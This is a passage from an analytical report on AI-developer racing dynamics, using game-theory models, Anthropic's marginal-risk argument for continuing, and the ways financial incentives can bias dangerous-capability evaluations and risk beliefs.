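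More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when the number of competitors is below the same cutoff, because firms then spend part of the extra money on precautions, but above the cutoff extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may support common rules because such rules would ease the pressure to keep pace with rivals. If so, an executive could warn of catastrophe, ask for regulation and spend billions on the next model without being inconsistent. That makes the insiders' testimony easier to believe, although a company that wanted rules to burden smaller competitors could behave the same way.

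### What the incentive to race consists of

Developers might race because they are in a hurry, because they ignore the danger they create for others in the race, or because they want to win. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each reason contributes. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all three stand to gain. Half of the total gain goes to one developer as a prize, and arriving earlier improves the odds of winning it.

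The benefit of one more month of delay is, here, the resulting cut in cumulative hazard. (Hazard adds up over time, so 1% a month for a year makes 12%, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe.) If all three developers delayed together, they would accept the month for a benefit of 0.25%, which equals their monthly discount rate. A developer choosing alone counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates, so it needs three times the benefit, or 0.75%. Delay also lowers its odds of winning the prize, and making up for that takes another 7.5%. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times what the group would require.

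The table shows the effect of each part. In the third row, developers still compete for the prize but take into account all of the hazard from their own research.

| | Benefit needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common rule for all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |
| Separate choices, no contest for a prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
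| Separate choices, own hazard fully counted | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |

Removing the contest alone closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and a common rule. Making developers count all the hazard they create, while keeping the contest, closes 42. These add up to more than 69 because the two forces amplify each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard is also more willing to gamble for the prize. The contest explains 91% of the gap if it is removed first and 39% if it is removed second, for an average of 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average drops to 44%, and ignored hazard explains more of the gap than the contest does.

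The 7.5% depends on an assumption and is not a measurement. Gan assumes that racing developers devote half of their computing power to capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to whatever value produces that result. This method attributes to the contest whatever part of that half impatience and ignored hazard cannot explain, including any part caused by bad judgment.

Developers with no prize to compete for would move exactly as fast as clear-sighted developers competing for one if they underestimated the hazard badly enough. Without a contest, they would still choose to spend 50% if they thought a month's delay was worth 0.75% when it was really worth 8.3%, which means seeing about one eleventh of the true hazard. They would believe that the chance of catastrophe at full speed was about 12%, when it was 75%. That error is large but conceivable, given how widely estimates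 differ.

The other numbers should also be treated with some caution. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. If the true figure is below about 12%, no contest of any strength produces the assumed 50%, presumably because impatience and ignored hazard alone push developers past 50%. The common rule's 0.06% amounts to a pause of several years, which no company has proposed.

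Some results look more robust. Adding competitors makes the race more dangerous in Gan's model, where the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more competitors increase the danger, even though their firms share a fixed pool of resources while each of Gan's has its own. Armstrong and colleagues find the same, except in some cases where teams know only their own capability. Restraint by a single developer helps only modestly in Gan's model. If one of three developers drops to the common rule's 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%.

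### Is there really a prize?

The outcome of Gan's contest depends heavily on how much developers gain by being first. If the contest is half as sensitive to arriving early, they spend 8% of their computing power on capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%.

There are reasons to doubt the value of being first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the argument that espionage could make any lead short-lived, and they stress that a winner who loses control of its AI gains nothing. Axios reports that freely downloadable Chinese models are closing the gap with American ones. Coming second can even be an advantage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that first-mover advantages lead firms to deploy prematurely, but that firms may also hold back to learn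 from their rivals' experience.

On the other hand, a developer may race mainly to avoid losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Companies also act on their own estimate of the prize. If they overestimate it, calm reflection could correct that mistake, even if they have judged the risk correctly. The pure race-incentive diagnosis therefore requires developers to be right about the prize as well as the risk.

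### What developers know about the risk and their rivals

These models assume that everyone knows how danger depends on speed and precautions, but real developers don't know this. Besides the 75% figure, Gan cites a forecasting group's 25% estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. These numbers do not all describe the same event, but they vary enough to leave a developer unsure whether racing is the only equilibrium in its situation or pacing would be stable.

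Developers also have to guess what their rivals want. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters, "We can't pause", because "the Chinese won't pause". Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States is responding to a race that it is partly creating. In the two-developer example, waiting was the better choice as long as the rival's chance of releasing stayed below about 71%, so misjudging the rival can lead to a race, as can misjudging the risk.

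The models still show that people can race without making any mistake, which is enough to make the race-incentive diagnosis possible, but they cannot show that the people now racing are making no mistakes.

### Who decides, and who gets hurt

The models treat each company as a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs, but the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* work for companies that are racing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 and said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Hubinger agreed publicly that the danger was real, but defended Anthropic as trying its best. A researcher may see the risk clearly when the investors or the executive approving a release do not. A company can also race without pressure from rivals if the people who decide collect most of the rewards and the people who object can only resign.

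The models also include only the competitors' own losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms from AI fall on third parties. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs firms only their future profits, and acknowledge that firms would find it easier to pace if they cared about wider losses. Gan's common rule likewise maximises the developers' joint gains, so the 6% chance of catastrophe it allows is the best level for three companies, and the public might well want a lower one.

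When outsiders bear part of the cost of a disaster, a developer may have reason to release even without a race. In the two-developer example, a disaster cost the releaser 100 and releasing alone brought in 5. If 60 of that 100 falls on outsiders, the releaser's expected loss is only 0.10 × 40 = 4, so releasing alone is worth 5 − 4 = +1. The developer then releases even if it is sure its rival will wait. The remedy here is to make the developer pay for more of the damage. *The Suicide Region* (2025) makes a related argument and derives how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again. But liability is limited because a company can lose no more than it owns, and after the disasters that worry Hubinger, nobody would be left to collect damages.

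## The view that continuing lowers overall risk

A developer that cared as much about outsiders as about itself would not need liability to hold it back. But it might still keep going if it thought stopping would leave everyone in more danger. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that one developer's pause could make the world less safe, because total risk depends on several developers. If one paused to put safety measures in place while others moved ahead without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

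In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes a researcher known as davidad, who called racing "the right move, not just for profit" but also for the chance that things go well for most people now alive.

### Adding little risk, or lowering it

This view is a form of the marginal-risk argument, in which a developer takes its rivals' conduct as given and compares total risk with and without its own restraint. Anthropic and its staff have made weaker and stronger versions of the argument. An earlier version of the company's policy let it lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental risk from Anthropic would be small". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, described a scenario in which others go ahead and Anthropic adds no risk. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic goes further and argues that a pause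 could make the world less safe, which would be true only if continuing lowered total risk.

A developer needs some other benefit to justify continuing unless doing so lowers total risk. But if rivals' conduct really is fixed, another dangerous model can lower the total only if it replaces a riskier one or helps people defend against it. Otherwise, the developer can lower the total only by changing what its rivals do.

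In the two-developer example, two releases with independent risks of 10% gave a 19% chance of at least one disaster. If the careful developer waits, only the rival's risk remains. Releasing therefore lowers the total only if the rival's risk would otherwise be above 19%, so the careful developer's influence has to cut that risk nearly in half, to 10%. A much more careful developer can lower the total with a smaller reduction. If its own model carries a 2% risk, the total is 11.8% (1 − 0.98 × 0.9), so the rival's risk only has to fall to 10% from above 11.8%.

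The argument is easier to make if a single system will decide the outcome, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose two developers are equally likely to build that system first. The careful developer's system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its rival's would have a 30% chance. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 20% if both stay in the race and 30% if the careful developer drops out.

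### The race to the top

Amodei calls Anthropic's influence on its rivals the "Race to the Top". As Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to get other companies to adopt them. It does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects with customers and the media. Other companies can also copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

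There is decent evidence that this works for written policies. Many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund write that such documents became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. It is harder to say how much any of this reduced the danger from a rival's model, which is what matters in the example above.

Influence can also increase risk. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change of policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent in return. Karnofsky thought this would do limited harm, because he did not believe any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's delay to Astra a few months later may not count as significant, but it suggests that developers had some willingness to slow down, which weaker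 commitments could reduce.

### Neither an error nor a trap

If degraded judgment is the problem, the developer would decide differently without pressure. But someone who believes that continuing lowers overall risk would continue even then, and may rate the danger as highly as any critic does.

The contrast with the race-incentive diagnosis is less obvious, since in both cases the developer continues because others do. The difference would show if someone offered to compensate the developer for everything it would lose by waiting, including customers and staff. A developer racing for its own benefit should accept the offer, but one that believes its presence makes the world safer should refuse, because the money would not make its rivals any more careful.

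Not everyone who holds this view thinks that developers are caught in a dilemma they would all like to escape. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and that the prisoner's dilemma does not fit present conditions. His reason is that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". But that could also be true in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would take advantage of the other's restraint. The situation would not be a prisoner's dilemma if a rival preferred a race to a joint pause.

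Suppose a rival puts the risk at 1%, for an expected loss of 1, and expects to gain 3 by catching up if everyone keeps releasing. It then gets 3 − 1 = 2 if both developers release and 0 if both wait. If the careful developer promised to wait and kept its promise, that would give this rival no reason to do the same.

Karnofsky is sad that there is so little interest in strong regulation, but he is "affirmatively excited" about the new policy. Others at Anthropic sound more trapped. The policy attributes the change to "a collective action problem", and Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which complains about competitive pressure. A person can believe that joint restraint would be best and that continuing is the safest choice until it arrives. But Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because, he says,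 authoritarian states must not build it first.

### Commitments its holders would still accept

Since the argument depends on others continuing without strong safety measures, people who hold it can promise restraint if others stop or adopt such measures. Anthropic made three promises about competitors in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix of such commitments. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic for now defines as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

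| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
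| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These promises don't cover the case that worries people most, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. They also require good evidence about rivals, and Karnofsky writes that it is very hard for Anthropic to know what protections its competitors have. He considers both the benefits and the drawbacks of these promises "pretty low".

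Other commitments apply whatever rivals do. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It will also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by a marginal-risk argument, it must explain how its models and protections compare with its rivals' and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors, must approve the report. Someone who holds this view can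 therefore accept strict duties to disclose and justify a decision, but not a promise to stop while careless rivals continue.

Amodei adds that if he and his colleagues ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, "we would stop". The marginal-risk argument does not support stopping in that case, because a developer whose system was very dangerous, but less so than its rivals', could still lower the total risk by continuing. Amodei is therefore accepting a limit beyond what the argument requires, although he states it in a parenthesis and does not specify a trigger.

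### An argument available to every developer

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new policy is that pointing to the other companies will become "a basically universal excuse" to go ahead, however risky that is, whenever holding back means giving up a lot. He adds that "reality does not grade on a curve". Being only as responsible as the least responsible major rival is no comfort if that rival's model is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. He expects Anthropic to do better than this because he thinks its people will choose to, not because they have committed to it.

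Any developer can use this excuse, because any developer can believe that it is the careful one. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a passage from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The passage describes an executive who is convinced they have the best chance, say 80%, of making superintelligence benefit humanity, and who therefore thinks they must be first.

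Several executives can believe this at the same time. In the example with one decisive system, suppose each developer puts its own risk at 10% and the other's at 30%. Each calculates that staying in the race lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 20%. They can't both be right. If both systems actually carry a 20% risk, the danger is the same whoever wins, so neither developer reduces it by staying. If competition leads them to take fewer precautions, the danger increases. Developers can therefore be right about how dangerous AI is in general but wrong about which of them is more careful.

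The argument can still be true for a developer that really is safer than its rivals. But without evidence about the developers' relative risks, an outsider can't tell which one that is, and so has little reason to accept the argument from any of them.

The journalist Garrison Lovely objects that a company which believes its own participation improves the race "can never decide not to race". That is a little too strong, because Anthropic has promised to delay if it has a clear lead or if all its close competitors are careful, and Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, though he doubts he could specify them in advance. Those circumstances may be rare in a close race. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and makes an important sacrifice to do so.

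### What a leader does to the pace

Amodei concedes a "real tension" in his strategy. The leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also speeds up the field. That acceleration could reverse the result in the one-system example, where the rival's system carried a 30% risk with or without a competitor. If the rival slowed down after the careful developer dropped out, and so brought its own risk below 20%, dropping out would be safer than staying.

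Gan's model gives some reason to take this seriously, since restraint by one developer led the others to slow down too. But no developer in the model is more careful than the others or inspires them to be careful, so the model leaves out the benefits Anthropic claims.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far from adequate. Someone who thought those standards nearly good enough could reasonably disagree.

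He also points to a footnote in which Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. A month earlier, in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei had called it "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. The size of that difference is probably the most important thing to find out here. A developer a few months behind might still attract good researchers and do useful safety work while putting much less pressure on the leader. If so, the argument would justify staying in the race but not trying to win it.

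### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. According to its signatories, Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, and that the share offering raised over $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

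Warning about a technology while racing to build it first is consistent if others will build it anyway and do it worse. The statement does not address that possibility, and the number of signatures does not settle it, because the signatories disagree about the danger itself. They include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who considers superintelligence a threat to everyone's life.

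Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, addresses the argument more directly. In comments reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), he warns against any company that persuades itself that "its own dominance is the greater good". Anthropic benefits from the conclusion that it should stay at the frontier, and people can come to believe things because they profit from them.

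Williams and Freund see a specific version of this problem in Anthropic's pause commitment. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They count this as a reason for dropping the commitment. But the incentive remains, because Anthropic can still use a marginal-risk argument to justify going ahead. Anthropic must publish its reasoning, though, so outsiders can at least check it.

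In October, Amodei had answered similar charges from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin's list included $500 billion in deals for computing power, the abandoned pause commitment, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei admitted some mistakes but replied that much of what Calvin criticised followed from the race to the top. He also argued that Anthropic's sacrifices for safety far outweighed the actions Calvin had listed, citing its support for a California safety law and its strong filters against biological misuse. His November essay, published twelve days after the statement, defends the same strategy.

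Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making these choices, though he thinks other considerations left it no choice in several cases. The choices are evidence that Anthropic is not guided only by profit. They are much weaker evidence that its presence at the frontier lowers total risk, since its leaders could sincerely believe that and be wrong.

### What a pause might signal

A pause could also change what rivals and governments believe about the danger. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that it took the risks seriously, and might have prompted action on the collective problem. They doubt that a published report would have the same effect if it called the risk unacceptably high and then justified deployment anyway.

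In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) makes a similar case at the level of countries. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. They would then negotiate a joint slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence. Even then, it would go as slowly as possible without letting China win.

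Karnofsky expects a pause by one company to backfire. He thinks there will be a long period in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't yet convince others that it is high. A company that paused during that period would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a call for a joint slowdown is more credible from a company that is on track to win.

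He wrote this in February 2026, and it may have described that month better than the following autumn. By then, many insiders had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Pachocki had said that OpenAI would hold back if necessary. A company that paused then would have had more support, although Bessent's view that the United States could not pause suggests the government might still not have followed.

Even if pausing alone is a mistake, the argument for continuing seems to create a duty to change the circumstances that make it one. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Soares is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you can do it more safely than the competition, but he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to change those circumstances. Williams and Freund likewise thought that Anthropic's efforts to secure stronger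 regulation fell short of what its own reasoning required.

Amodei has since proposed ways for companies and governments to slow down together, which partly answers this criticism, but he still tells the public that a pause is infeasible. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that developers are partly responsible for political will. When the head of a leading developer says that nobody will stop, other developers and governments have one more reason to believe it and act accordingly.

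## How incentives can distort beliefs about risk

So far, this report has attributed distorted beliefs to pressure and the race to payoffs. But people can also hold a belief partly because it is pleasant or profitable, which is called a motivated belief. If the rewards of a release make its risk look smaller to a developer, both diagnoses can be true of that developer.

In the two-developer example, a developer that could gain 5 by releasing alone, and saw a 10% chance of losing 100, preferred to wait as long as its rival waited. Suppose the gain rises to 8. If the developer still estimates the risk correctly, releasing alone looks worth 8 − 10 = −2, so it waits. If the gain stays at 5 but the estimate drops to 7%, releasing alone looks worth 5 − 7 = −2, and it waits again. But if the larger gain also causes the lower estimate, releasing alone looks worth 8 − 7 = +1, so the developer releases,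 even though its true expected payoff is −2. Either better judgment or a smaller gain would have prevented this release.

Experimental evidence suggests that stakes shift beliefs. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) cites a study by Mayraz in which people became buyers or sellers at some future price and had an incentive to predict that price accurately. Their predictions still varied with whether they stood to gain from a high or low price. In a study by Eil and Rao, people who learned how they ranked on IQ reacted too little to bad news and about correctly to good news. The bias disappeared when the ranks were random.

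These are findings about individuals. Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, wanted to know when such beliefs spread through a whole organisation.

### A model of collective denial

In Bénabou's model, a group works on a joint project and everyone sees the same news about it. If the news is bad, each member can accept it, or deny it by ignoring it, forgetting it or explaining it away. Members who accept bad news stop working on the project, and members who deny it push ahead. Until the results come, members enjoy or dread what they expect to happen.

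Denial therefore makes the wait more pleasant, but the denier puts effort into a project that should stop and suffers part of the resulting harm. Deniers also can't fool themselves completely, because people who know they tend to forget bad news will not fully trust their memory of good news.

Suppose the project is worth 2 after good news and −3 after bad news, and the chance of good news is 80%. A member's result depends 20% on their own action and 80% on the others' average action. Pushing ahead takes effort that counts as a loss of 0.1, and anticipation counts 0.3 times as much as the result.

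Suppose bad news arrives, and all the other members accept it and stop. A member who also accepts it gets 0. A member who denies it loses 0.1 in effort and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 from the harm, but gains 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 from looking forward to a project worth 2. The total is −0.10, so a member who denies the news is slightly worse off than one who accepts it.

Now suppose the others deny the news and push ahead. A member who accepts it still loses 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 from what the others do, and another 0.3 × 2.4 = 0.72 from dreading that loss. A member who joins the denial loses 0.1 in effort and the full 3 from the project. But this member believes the project has an 80% chance of being good, so they expect a payoff of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 and gain 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 from looking forward to it.

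| | Others accept the bad news | Others deny it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member accepts it | 0 | −3.12 |
| Member denies it | −0.10 | −2.80 |

The payoffs are those of an assurance game, except that the members choose what to believe. Everyone is far better off if all of them accept the news, but nobody gains by accepting it alone.

Denial spreads here because the others' denial makes the truth worse, and a worse truth is harder to accept. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". It depends on the project doing harm if it continues after bad news. If the project were still mildly useful, the others' persistence would improve everyone's prospects and make the bad news easier to admit. Bénabou gives a firm like Enron as an example of denial that spreads, and a bank that issues ordinary mortgages as an example of denial that limits itself.

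Acceptance and denial can both be stable if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL),

where q is the chance of good news, θH and θL are the project's worth after good and bad news, and α is the weight of a member's own action. The left side is the temptation to think well of the project that exists whatever others do, here 0.2 × 5 = 1. The right side is the loss that other people's denial inflicts, here 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. When the condition holds, there is a range of weights on anticipation for which the group can settle into either state. With these numbers, it runs from about 0.21 to 0.35. Below that range everyone accepts the news, and above it everyone denies it.

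A larger prize can push a group into denial. If the project is worth 3 after good news instead of 2, a member who denies bad news while everyone else accepts it gets 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 = +0.20, more than the 0 from accepting it. Realism is then no longer stable, even though the bad news is as bad as before and nobody is in more of a hurry.

Frontier developers resemble the organisations that Bénabou considers most at risk. Those organisations work on new and complex technologies that are usually profitable but have a small chance of disaster, and their members can't easily escape the consequences. An AI researcher can resign, but a catastrophe that affected everyone would still affect them. The same logic could apply between companies, since a rival's recklessness makes the truth about AI risk more unpleasant for everyone else. Bénabou also finds that when managers affect their staff more than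 their staff affect them, the staff tend to adopt the managers' beliefs.

However, employees who publicly put the chance of human extinction above 10% are hardly in denial about AI in general. Any denial at these companies is probably about something narrower, such as whether the current model has crossed a threshold or whether the company's own safeguards are better than its rivals'. Bénabou's model shows only that such denial is possible. When he published it, nobody had formally studied motivated beliefs at the level of a whole firm, and his evidence about organisations came from case studies and official investigations.

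### When the lowest estimate decides

A developer can release a model because it underestimated the risk, even if nobody wants the risk to be low. Suppose five careful developers have similar models, and each would release its model only if it put the chance of disaster below 5%. The true chance is 10%. Their honest estimates are 4%, 7%, 10%, 13% and 16%, which average 10%. Only the developer with the 4% estimate releases. An outsider may look for the pressure that made this estimate 6 points too low, even though no pressure was involved.

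*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. In the paper's model, everyone wants to act only if acting serves the common good. Each person estimates the value of acting with a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative, but the most favourable estimate decides whether anyone acts.

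If the developers' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, a single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly estimating the risk at below 5%. With five developers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. If motivated belief lowered every estimate by 3 points, that chance would rise to 88%.

One developer's honest mistake in releasing can also start a race, because developers that had rightly waited may then do better by releasing too, as in the two-developer game.

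The 58% figure depends on the errors being independent. Real developers use similar tests and read the same research, so their errors probably overlap, which weakens the curse. But developers are not a random sample of people who have thought about the risk. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't take an action only because they once judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. People who consider frontier models too dangerous to build mostly don't run frontier developers, so even the average estimate in the industry may be too low.

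Deciding on a quiet day doesn't reduce the curse, because the developers were already calm. Sharing estimates would help. If all five accepted their average or median estimate of 10%, none would release. Developers who can't share estimates can each consider what it would mean if they alone thought a release was safe, and require a lower estimate before releasing. To bring the chance of a wrong release back down to 16%, all five would have to lower their cutoff from 5% to about 0.9%. This cutoff is less restrictive than it sounds, because only one of the five estimates has to fall below it. A model with a true risk of 3% would still be released about 87% of the time.

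Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour deferring to the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought nobody should. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted online, emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that deference to authority may have stopped too many people from acting in the past. Neither answer settles the historical question, but the objection seems weaker for AI releases, where profit and competition, like the curse, make release more likely. It is stronger for employees, because a norm of deferring to colleagues would also discourage a lone researcher from publishing a warning.

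### Reading a test when the answer is expensive

Karnofsky's account of his work at Anthropic describes a link between payoffs and beliefs at the company. Under its old policy, Anthropic was preparing for ASL-4, the next level of protection after the one it had activated in May 2025. Karnofsky was worried about the thresholds for AI that could help with weapons of mass destruction or dramatically speed up AI research. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross these thresholds within two years. By then, Anthropic would need to protect its models against theft by state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much.

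Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company", and he saw little public benefit in doing so. For these reasons, he felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capabilities.

The company had treated uncertainty differently when the consequence was less severe. The tests for biological weapons had also left it in what Anthropic (2026) calls a "zone of ambiguity", and it switched on the stronger protections as a precaution. It could build those protections at reasonable cost, so an ambiguous result did not threaten to halt its work. If an equally ambiguous result could lead to a pause, people would have just as much room to interpret it and a much stronger reason to interpret it favorably.

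Incentives can distort a risk assessment even if nobody falsifies anything. Suppose a test detects a dangerous capability 80% of the time. A team accepts every reassuring result, but repeats the test twice after an alarming one and believes the alarm only if all three results agree. If the errors are independent, the team detects the capability only 0.8³, or about 51%, of the time. The bias arises because the team never repeats a reassuring test. Repeating the alarming ones looks like good practice, and it does prevent false alarms. If the test wrongly flags a harmless model 20% of the time, requiring three alarms cuts this to 0.8%.

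Anthropic faced a similar asymmetry, though with less at stake, when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It had to judge whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If Anthropic had concluded that it could, the company would have had to write a formal case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned AI, a much smaller burden than a pause. Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model could not, but admitted that this judgment relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

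The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of them initially chose something other than "unlikely" when asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers and afterwards reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

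METR had no reason to think that the follow-up put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries. According to Anthropic, the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. That may well be true, but employees who had said "unlikely" got no chance to reconsider. The survey's wording also leaned towards a reassuring result. It covered capabilities "we don't expect to see", and its lowest option included every probability from 0 to 50%.

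METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, based partly on its own tests and partly on the lack of credible reports of such automation after months of public use. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release the model with its existing protections, but that its system for making that decision had broken down. Anthropic was probably right, but its method could have led it to the same conclusion even if that conclusion had been wrong.

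The wording of a rule can be as ambiguous as a test result. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 after rating its cybersecurity capability as "High". Under the company's framework, that rating seemed to require safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside critics, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

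### Changing the payoffs

If payoffs cause some of the misjudgment, changing them may improve judgment as well as behaviour. In the example of collective denial, suppose that anyone who pushes ahead despite bad news later has to pay an extra 0.4. When everyone else is in denial, the charge lowers the payoff from joining them from −2.80 to −3.22, below the −3.12 from accepting the news. Accepting the news is also better when the others accept it, so denial is no longer stable. Nobody ends up paying the charge, because nobody has a reason to deny the news. Making developers liable for damage could have this effect, at least for disasters small enough that they could pay.

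A strict self-imposed rule can do the opposite, because it penalizes accepting the news. Suppose that anyone who accepts it loses 0.2 because work must then pause. Even if everyone else accepts the news, accepting it is now worth −0.20, while denying it is still worth −0.10. Members who would have accepted the news without the rule now have a reason to deny it. A real pause would cause a far larger loss, but it might also prevent harm that the example leaves out, so the example shows only how such a rule can backfire.

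Karnofsky similarly expects honest risk reports to be easier to write under Anthropic's policy now that certain findings don't trigger drastic self-imposed consequences. This is plausible, but a report that a model is dangerous could still upset customers or delay a launch. And if the finding doesn't require any action, the report protects people only if someone is persuaded to act.

He also concluded that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Missing such a target is embarrassing but not ruinous, so people have less reason to deny missing it. But the protections he considered out of reach were the ones Anthropic's old policy required for its most dangerous future models. A developer that commits only to achievable protections will make more honest assessments, but it may have no rule for the cases where one matters most.

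### Letting someone else judge

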